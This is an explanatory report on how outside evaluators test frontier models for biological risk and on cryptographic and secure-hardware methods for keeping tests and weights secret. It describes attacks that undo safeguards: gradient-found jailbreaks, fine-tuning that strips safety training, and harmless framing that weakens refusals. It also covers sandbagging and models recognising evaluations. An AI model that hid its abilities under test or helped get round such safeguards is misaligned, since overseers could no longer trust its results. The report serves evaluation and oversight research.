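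For one of its own tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory problems, OpenAI reports both the raw score and the top of this range. GPT-5.4's raw score was 65%, which rose to 83.8% when refusals were counted as correct. The indicative threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. Counting them as correct reduces the risk of missing a danger but causes more false alarms.

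SecureBio's comparison with earlier models has the same weakness. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Its score is therefore based on less than a tenth of the test, and nobody knows how it would have done on the rest.

A model can also state a refusal and still give part of the answer. GPT-5.5 refused 23% of the Screening Evasion attempts wholly or in part, but it usually submitted a partly correct solution in those attempts. SecureBio found the same on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent plans and carries out a protein design. On the planning task, the model stated a refusal in every run, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help" would have counted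 every one of those runs as a refusal.

Switching off the API filter shows the model's ability more clearly but prevents a fair test of the safeguards that customers will encounter. SecureBio tests those safeguards with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. It drew no firm conclusion from GPT-5.5's results because earlier models had been tested with their filters on. It ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after a limited release, with the safeguards in place. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

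### Conversations with experts

Besides running the automated tests, SecureBio had three staff members talk with the two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. The three, who had doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, wanted to find out how willing the model was to answer risky questions and how much it knew.

The biologists found that the model would discuss concepts but tended to withhold practical detail. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much the model could help a novice, but an experienced person might still benefit from advice on research directions and likely bottlenecks. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened the refusals. The biologists did not systematically try to get past the refusals, so the assessment does not show what a determined attacker could achieve.

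In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an expert's unpublished follow-up study. In another, it misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out. The model's refusals made it hard for two of the three biologists to establish how much it knew about their own areas of virology.

SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It based this on the model's strong reasoning, its inconsistent caution and uncertainty about whether its safeguards would hold. The report sets no pass mark and does not recommend for or against release. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI classes the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level at which it requires additional safeguards.

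### Is query access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that tests of this kind can't support strong conclusions about safety. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they hold that queries can't rule out a dangerous ability. Their reason is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter and will miss failures that occur only with inputs no person would think of.

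An evaluator with access to the weights can search for such inputs more efficiently by using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. Some of the attacks this search finds look like gibberish to people. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

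Evaluators can also look for hidden abilities by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge may remain. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can do the same will be better able to estimate what the model could do for someone who stole its weights, or for a customer allowed to fine-tune it.

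Evaluators could also study the model's internal activity as it processes a question. If a model answers badly on some hazardous subject but its internal activity distinguishes correct statements from false ones, it may contain more knowledge of the subject than its answers show. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as promising but imperfect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without such methods to doing biology without a microscope. They also argue that inspecting a model's internals could reveal harmful abilities that don't appear in the settings an evaluator tests.

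### Underperformance and test recognition

Refusals are visible in a transcript, but a model that deliberately gives wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging, would look the same as one that didn't know the right answers. On the VCT, for instance, GPT-5.5 refused no questions and got 48% wrong, and the score alone doesn't reveal whether any of those errors were deliberate.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. In one test it gave the model a reason to score below 50%, and the model still scored 99.6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models not to sandbag on another group of Apollo's tests.

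But the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In 52% of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, its text showed at least moderate awareness that its behaviour was being evaluated, and in some it named the kind of test. The figure was zero when it had no such reason. Its good performance may therefore show only that it behaves well when it recognises this type of test. Across all of Apollo's tests, the rate of such remarks was 22.1%, up from 17.3% and 11.7% for pre-release versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively.

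These rates count only what the model wrote down, so an evaluator needs to see as much of its reasoning as possible. OpenAI can share that reasoning without releasing the weights. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it there.

### Deeper access without the weights

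Query access is a good starting point, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit. Evaluators can use the same method on any model, repeat it with little effort and observe how the system behaves in practice, while deeper access brings more risk. Querying the product with its safeguards on is the most direct test of what ordinary customers could do with a model, but it is much less informative about what someone could do after stealing the weights.

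Developers can also give evaluators more than ordinary query access while keeping the weights on their own servers. The simplest step is to supply a version of the model that rarely refuses. They can also let evaluators fine-tune the model through an API, as OpenAI did for customers of GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues propose an API through which evaluators could run almost any procedure on a model without being able to copy it. In one variant, the evaluators develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one.

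Such an API would be hard to design, because some internal measurements would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for developers to object to particular requests. Alternatively, evaluators could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer this too, but consider it unfeasible for now.

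These arrangements protect the developer better than the evaluator. An evaluator that fine-tunes the model through the developer's API exposes both its training examples and its test questions to the developer. Training examples chosen to bring out a dangerous ability may be more sensitive than the questions.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence of how much results change with deeper access. This time OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, which had no API filter and no trained refusals, alongside the version it planned to launch. The launch version refused outright on the test of evading DNA screening, so SecureBio could not have learned the model's ability on this task from that version alone. The railfree version set a new record, and on most attempts it found a known way past a commercial screening system, although SecureBio considers the method inconvenient in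 practice.

The difference was much smaller on ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. The launch version recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and the railfree version recovered 85%. Removing refusals can matter much less on a task that looks like ordinary research than on an openly hazardous one. It could not affect the VCT score, because GPT-5.5 had refused nothing on that test.

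Government evaluators had already received similar help with GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute versions that refused fewer requests for their cybersecurity tests. The US evaluators used the launch version for their manual work and switched to the less restricted version when the launch version refused.

All these comparisons concern refusals. They support giving evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but they don't show how much more evaluators would find by fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity.

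### Payment, independence and publication

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may be reluctant to criticise it. SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and adds rules of its own. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment, and it promises to disclose which applies. It accepts no payment that depends on the results and lets no developer control its research. These rules cover money and direct influence, but the developer still decides which evaluators get access to its next model.

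Under the standard, SecureBio also asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned release, and for another without filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it has to say so in the public report.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own report, which it publishes alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate. The developer sees the report first and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but the developer can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds anything that could help someone do harm. If it cuts material from the report, it tells readers whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

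Other evaluators work under different terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public post. METR says this was because it received sensitive information during the evaluation, including answers to a risk questionnaire and access to the railfree model and its raw reasoning.

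## Keeping test and model secret by cryptography: hashmarks and TRUCE

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 by sending it queries, so it had to trust OpenAI not to keep the questions. Cryptography can replace part of that trust. A hashmark publishes a test's questions but hides the answers, so a developer can run the test without the evaluator. TRUCE, a system from Microsoft Research India, can keep the whole test secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a score without seeing the secret data used to compute it.

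### Publishing the questions but not the answers

A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. Changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string except by guessing.

Websites use hashes to check passwords. The site stores only the hash of each password, then hashes whatever the user types and looks for a match. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applies this to tests of dangerous knowledge:

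1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash the answers and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, hash these answers too, and return them.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions, each with the hash of its answer.
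5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

The auditor can tell whether the experts agree without reading their answers. The developer keeps the weights and can run the test at any time without anyone's permission, so there is no wait for agreement or access. A short program marks the answers. Anyone else who downloads the file gets the questions but not the answer key, which WMDP does include.

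A hashmark does not provide full mutual secrecy, because the developer reads every question. Bricman describes the protocol but doesn't test it on a model.

### Guessing the answers

An attacker can hash one possible answer after another until one matches. If each hash takes 0.1 seconds, trying a million possible answers takes about 28 hours on one processor, but trying all four options of a multiple-choice question takes only 0.4 seconds. A set of multiple-choice questions like WMDP therefore can't become a hashmark.

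Bricman's first defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests for argon2id, a password-hashing function, one hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. A million guesses would take nearly two years on one core, although an attacker with 1,000 cores would need only 17 hours. Each guess also uses 100 MiB of memory, which makes it harder to run many guesses at once on specialised chips. The developer has to use the same slow function, so marking 1,000 answers would take about 17 hours on one core.

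The experts also add the text of the question to the answer before they hash it, a precaution called salting. This forces an attacker to hash a list of chemical names again for each question, instead of hashing the list once and looking up every answer in the resulting table.

Neither defence helps much if a question has few plausible answers, so Bricman wants questions whose answers are obscure but unambiguous. He suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, or for its structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text. But chemists can write ethanol in SMILES as CCO or OCC, which produce unrelated hashes, so the experts and the developer must agree on one form in advance.

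Language models make guessing easier. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Someone can then hash each answer and compare it with the published hash to confirm which, if any, is right. At a minute per hash, checking all 100 takes less than two hours.

Bricman accepts that slow hashing and salting are the only obstacles to this attack. He replies that a model that finds the answer within 100 attempts already had some of the knowledge, and that a hashmark only needs to make the attack more work than other ways of finding the answer. Revealing only the total number of correct answers would not solve the problem either, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total changed.

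### What hashing leaves out

Hash comparison accepts only exact matches, so a model scores zero if it misspells the right chemical or gets five of six steps right. Hashing therefore cannot be used to grade the free-text protocols that RAND's grader marked, or agentic tasks with partial credit, such as those in ABC-Bench. It mostly tests recall of exact facts, which is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

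Bricman sees one advantage in the lack of partial credit. Someone could use a public test as feedback to train a model to answer hazardous questions. A hashmark would be a poor tool for this because it gives no credit for getting closer to an answer, and each attempt takes a minute of computing.

The protocol also relies on the developer's honesty. A developer can claim a low score to make its model look safe, or a perfect one to impress investors, and nobody else can check the claim. The protocol also can't detect a model that deliberately gives wrong answers. Bricman concludes that hashmarks in this form are useful only to developers who sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

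A more basic objection is that the questions can be hazardous even without the answers. A list of questions shows attackers which subjects experts think worth hiding. Bricman cites a report on al-Qaeda's files, which found that the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly warned that such weapons were easy to make. Some questions also reveal technical details, since asking why a method fails at its fourth step implies that the first three work. WMDP and ABC-Bench both withheld some questions or prompts, not just answers.

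One remedy is to mix the sensitive questions with harmless ones so that attackers waste their effort. But if only 100 of 1,000 questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% overall and miss every sensitive one, or score 10% and get them all right. Bricman thinks both extremes very unlikely, but smaller distortions would be common. The auditor could reduce these distortions by keeping a private list of the sensitive questions, but the developer would have to submit its results for each question.

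Bricman also suggests releasing the questions in stages, with the correct answers to one stage forming the key that decrypts the next. The most sensitive questions would then reach only people or models that already knew a lot. But a model that got one answer wrong in the first stage might never see the second, however much it knew about the rest.

### Hiding the questions and the weights: TRUCE

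*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect the whole test, mainly against contamination. It cites a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The TRUCE software supports five arrangements, which differ in whom the participants must trust.

| Arrangement | How the test runs | Whom the participants must trust |
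|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | The evaluator queries the model through an API | The developer, which sees the test |
| Trusted dataset owner | The evaluator runs an openly available model | The evaluator, to run the test correctly |
| Trusted third party | An intermediary receives the model and the test | The intermediary, which sees both |
| Confidential computing | A secure enclave receives both in encrypted form | The maker of the hardware |
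| Secure multi-party computation | The two sides compute the score together | Each other, but only to follow the protocol |

SecureBio's assessments use the first arrangement, and NIST's evaluation programme uses the third. The last two let both sides keep their material secret from each other without an intermediary that can read everything.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing them. Suppose, for example, that the model is a single weight, w = 7, and the test is a single input, x = 6. The two sides want to calculate the product without telling each other their numbers. Their arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −24 counts as 76.

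Before the test, the developer receives two random numbers, a = 31 and c₁ = 20, and the evaluator receives b = 58 and c₂ = 78. The numbers are random except that c₁ + c₂ equals a × b, which is 98 in two digits. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The developer sends w − a = 7 − 31 = 76. The evaluator sends x − b = 6 − 58 = 48.
2. The developer calculates 7 × 48 + 20 = 56. The evaluator calculates 76 × 58 + 78 = 86.
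3. When they add 56 and 86, they get 42, which is 7 × 6.

This works because wx = w(x − b) + (w − a)b + ab. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from the message 76, since it doesn't know a and every possible weight is equally likely. The developer likewise learns nothing about x from the 48 it receives.

In a real test, each side would keep its part of the result after each multiplication and use it in the next step. The two sides would combine their parts only at the end, to obtain the number of correct answers. A language model consists largely of multiplications and additions like these. Its other operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, need more elaborate protocols. The random numbers can come from a neutral party before the test or from a further cryptographic procedure.

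TRUCE does this with an existing system called EzPC. Both sides must know the model's architecture, which some developers would rather hide. EzPC also assumes that each side runs the agreed program faithfully, although Rajore and colleagues note that other systems don't make this assumption. Even then, the evaluator has no guarantee that the developer enters the weights of the model it plans to release.

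### What the protection costs

Rajore and colleagues timed a trusted third party, a secure enclave and EzPC, all on Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The times for the language models are averages over ten inputs of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

| Model | Parameters | Third party (seconds per item) | Secure enclave (seconds per item) | EzPC (seconds per item) | Data exchanged by EzPC (GB per item) |
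|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Airavata | 7 billion | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.2 | 15 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 39 |

The secure enclave added 18% to the running time of the smallest model but 1% to that of Llama 2. EzPC took 965 times as long as the unprotected run for BERT-Base and 232 times as long for Llama 2. The ratio is lower for Llama 2 because its unprotected run was slower. Even so, the two larger models took about nine times as long under EzPC as BERT-Base.

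At these rates, the full test of 5,153 items on Llama 2 would take about 17.6 hours with EzPC, compared with under five minutes without protection, and the two machines would exchange about 199 terabytes. A test of 300 questions would take only an hour, but that depends on the 24-gigabit-per-second connection between the machines. On a one-gigabit connection, sending the data alone would take more than a day.

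So a week is long enough to run a short test of this kind on a model the size of Llama 2. But the strongest models are much larger, and many write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each token requires another pass through the model, which adds time and data.

Multi-party computation also makes it harder to investigate a strange result. If only the score is revealed, the evaluator can't tell a wrong answer from a refusal or a formatting error. The two sides can agree to show the answers to the evaluator alone, which would also let people or a model grader mark free text. But the developer may then worry about what the answers reveal.

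### Auditing a test that nobody else can see

A developer that gets a bad score on a secret test may suspect that the questions were poor. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that private benchmarks raise problems of trust.

Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor pick k test questions at random and that the evaluator reveal them with their answers. If all k are good, the auditor can conclude that at least a fraction α of all the test questions are good, with an error probability of about αᵏ. For α = 0.95 and k = 100, this is about 0.6%.

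The audit exposes 100 questions to the auditor. That is only 1% of a 10,000-item benchmark, but a third of the laboratory's 300 virus questions. If the auditor checks only 30 questions, a test in which one question in twenty is bad will pass about a fifth of the time.

A dishonest evaluator could wait to see which questions the auditor picks and then write good ones only for those picks. To prevent this, the evaluator first sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each question. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box: the auditor can't see inside, and the evaluator can't change the contents after sending it. The auditor then chooses which boxes to open, and the evaluator supplies the keys.

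The evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and run a bad one on the model. So the developer and the auditor should receive the same commitments, and the evaluator should prove that the test it ran matches them. With a secure enclave this is simple, because the enclave can open the commitments and run the test they contain. With multi-party computation the evaluator needs a zero-knowledge proof.

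The auditor doesn't always have to see the questions. If a program can check the property being audited, such as whether the answers are spread evenly over the options, the two sides can run it under the same protection as the test and reveal only the result. A program can't judge whether a virology question reflects a real obstacle in the laboratory, so an expert would still have to read some of the questions. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their audits may miss faults in a benchmark.

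Hashmarks have the opposite problem, because nobody can inspect the answers, although anyone can judge the questions. If all the experts make the same error, the auditor's check for agreement will not catch it.

### Proving a score to outsiders

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The main weakness of the hashmark protocol is that the developer can report any score it likes, and such a proof could fix this. Bricman suggested this in 2023 but considered the tools immature.

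*P⁴Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to a benchmark of public mathematical problems with private answers. A company submits a proof that its model's answers are correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answers. Future models therefore can't pick up the answers from the published results.

The benchmark uses two types of problem that are hard to solve but easy to check. In Boolean satisfiability, the task is to set many variables to "true" or "false" so that a long logical formula comes out true. In the discrete logarithm problem, the task is to find x in an equation such as 3ˣ = 13, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The answer is 4, since 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 13. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method on ordinary computers finds x in a reasonable time.

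A well-known proof by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how someone can demonstrate knowledge of x without revealing it:

1. The prover picks a random number r = 5 and sends t = 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.
2. The checker replies with a random number, c = 2.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx = 5 + 2 × 4 = 13.
4. The checker confirms that 3ˢ equals t × 13ᶜ. Both sides leave a remainder of 12.

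The checker can't work out x from s = 13 because r is secret. A prover who didn't know x could prepare a convincing reply to only one value of c, and real proofs draw c from an enormous range. Zhao and colleagues use a more general type of proof called a zk-SNARK, which can handle any calculation that can be written as a system of equations. The proof is short, and the checker doesn't have to exchange messages with the prover. Zhao and colleagues report that their tests distinguish between leading models and that making and checking the proofs is practical.

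### From mathematics to dangerous capabilities

Unlike a mathematical problem, a question about why a virus culture died doesn't contain everything needed to check its answer, so the experts would have to supply a reference answer, perhaps as a hash. The developer could then prove that it has an answer with the same hash, but this would again limit the test to short, exact answers.

The incentives are different too. A company that takes a mathematics test wants a high score and will prove every correct answer it has. On a test of weapons knowledge, a developer may prefer a low score, which it can get by leaving correct answers unproved. A proof that someone holds the right answer also doesn't show whether the model, a person or an ordinary program found it.

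For dangerous capabilities, the proof would therefore have to cover the whole run, showing that a model with particular weights answered every question on the list and got a certain number right. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which the developer publishes a hash of the weights and proves that the model with those weights achieved the reported score. This is fairly straightforward for multiple-choice tests. When a model writes a program, the proof has to cover every token in the right order and then the running of the program, which is much harder if the text must stay secret.

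Outsiders would also need evidence that the hash belongs to the released model, since a developer could otherwise test a weaker one. A developer could still word the questions badly and produce a valid proof of a low score, so the evaluator would have to fix the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. The developer would still see the questions unless the two sides combined the proof with multi-party computation or a secure enclave.

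### What proofs cost on large models

A proof of a whole run takes far more computing than the run itself. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and these can take up far more memory than the model.

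Provers save work by checking many results at once. For example, they can prove that two tables of numbers were multiplied correctly by checking a single random combination of all the entries in the product. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass this check. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, used this technique on parts of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For one multiplication, it reduced the number of conditions to check from roughly 88 million to 3.8 million. Proving that multiplication still took 204,138 seconds (more than two days) on a workstation, and a full answer involves many multiplications. Wang expected graphics processors to make the method several orders of magnitude faster.

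Other systems are already much faster. The speeds in the table come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 2.6 | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | 1.4 | Xia and colleagues |
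| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 44 | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 tokens a second | 111 | Solberg |

The last two rows come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation they cover, and proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Proving the answers to 300 questions of this length would cost $19 and take under eight hours on one graphics processor. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose the weights. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

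FlashProve, from Anthropic, does hide the weights. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps to explain the speed. According to Solberg, each proof by default covers a text of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the next token the model would write. This would suit multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. If each of WMDP's 3,668 questions filled all 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about nine and a half hours on one H100. Long free-text answers need a proof for every token. FlashProve can also check whole replies, but to a looser standard.

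Researchers have also tried to avoid proving a model's whole computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only a sample of a model's layers, and reports one run of it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses multi-party computation to check that a company ran the promised model. For one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method its authors knew of.

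Because proofs need whole numbers, Sable replaces the original model with a whole-number version, and the two don't behave identically. In Solberg's results, they chose the same next token 86.3% of the time on a standard set of Wikipedia text. For two related models, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original's. A developer that proved a score this way would have to release the whole-number version, or show separately that the original is no more dangerous.

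## Double-blind evaluation in secure hardware: the Gemini pilot

In the TRUCE timings, a secure enclave was far faster than multi-party computation, but using one requires both sides to trust the company that makes the chip. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced that they had used an enclave to test a commercial Gemini model on secret prompts, building on a much smaller trial from 2024.

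### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used only public material. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

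*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each organisation put its own material on a server running PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working with data that the user isn't allowed to see. Each also uploaded a mock version with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write and try out the test code without touching the real material. Both sides then read and approved the code. PySyft sent the model and the questions to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

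With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours, which is consistent with these timings. Trask and colleagues also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal permission to take part, which may well have been the longest wait, but they published no figure for it.

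The trial showed that a company and a government institute could jointly approve a computation and run it in an H100 enclave, but not that either would trust the enclave with anything valuable. It used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and five biology questions, too few to measure knowledge of the subject. The secrecy was also incomplete by design, because Anthropic could read the institute's test code and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues add that the trial covered only benchmarking, not methods that need access to a model's internals.

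### A commercial model and unused prompts

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the 2026 pilot. Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The model had been generally available since July 2025, so the pilot was a trial of the method and not a pre-deployment check.

The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve to replace those already in use, and for the pilot it provided reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. The people who wrote them worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards.

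The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out this test. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls it a think tank that wants to make audits of AI companies possible, and says that it isn't exactly trying to be the auditor. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

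*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Its authors come from the five organisations that took part, so it is not an independent check. The table shows who saw what in AVERI's test.

| Material | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Results | Yes, in a confidential report | Yes | No |

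The "No" entries under Google hold only if the enclave and its software worked as the participants describe.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

A computer's operator can normally read everything in its memory, and can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Chip makers designed enclaves so that cloud customers would not have to trust the operator.

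The first protection is memory encryption. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that removed the memory modules would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

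Encrypted memory is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the test questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which program is running, and they learn this through measurement. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. A common way to chain these hashes together is

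mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the i-th layer of software, H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. If someone changes a single character of the operating system, its measurement and all the later ones come out different.

The chip then produces the attestation, a signed report that contains the measurements. The signing key comes from the secrets inside the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each party also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so the operator can't present an old report made before the software changed. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created. The parties encrypt what they send with this key, so a go-between that passes on a genuine report still can't read the data.

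A measurement identifies a piece of software but doesn't reveal what it does. To check that, the parties need reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. In an ordinary build, details such as the date can end up in the file and change its hash. With a reproducible build, AVERI, or anyone it trusts, can read the source, build the program, hash it and compare the result with the attestation. If the operator has substituted other software, the hashes will differ, and one honest checker is enough to expose the substitution.

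This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because manufacturers keep that code closed. Trask and colleagues accept this, since the parties already depend on the manufacturer for the signature. They also argue that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't use it to single out one evaluator. The attestation records the firmware version, so a party can refuse to use a machine whose firmware is too old.

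### Hiding the code as well

Two people can use an enclave to compute something from their secrets. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They load a short open-source program that compares two numbers, reports who has more and deletes everything. They send their balances only after both have checked the attestation.

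In the millionaires' problem, both millionaires can read the program that compares their wealth, but the two sides in a model test may not want to share their code. The software that runs the model contains the developer's trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. If AVERI can't read Google's code, it can't rule out that the code sends copies of the prompts to Google.

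Trask and colleagues solve this by restricting what the hidden code can do. Even a secret program is made of small operations that aren't secret. A model's value may lie in which tables of numbers it multiplies and in what order, but the function that multiplies two tables is in PyTorch, a free software library. Google can therefore black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list when Google submits the code, and AVERI reads everything else.

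An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way, but the list must be stricter because the evaluator's code handles the developer's model and the evaluator receives the output. A dishonest evaluator could try to smuggle out the model's weights disguised as results. A test that returns only one score leaves almost no room for this. Three hundred answers of 6 kilobytes each total 1.8 megabytes, which is little compared with a model of many gigabytes but could add up over thousands of runs. The developer can guard against this by limiting how much each run returns.

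### From approval to shutdown

PySyft takes the two sides through the following steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them starts and pays for the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
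4. Each side uploads its code and its secret material in encrypted form.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and approves it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose in advance, or to both.
7. They shut the enclave down.

The Gemini pilot used a virtual machine on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's memory and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the model's weights to the machine and ran the model with its own server software. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the machine and decrypted the answers after they left it.

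### Whom AVERI had to trust

An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the customer. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company, but it also owned the model, so it was the party AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, increases the trust that an evaluator must place in Google. The operating system inside the enclave had a similar weakness. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the exact file.

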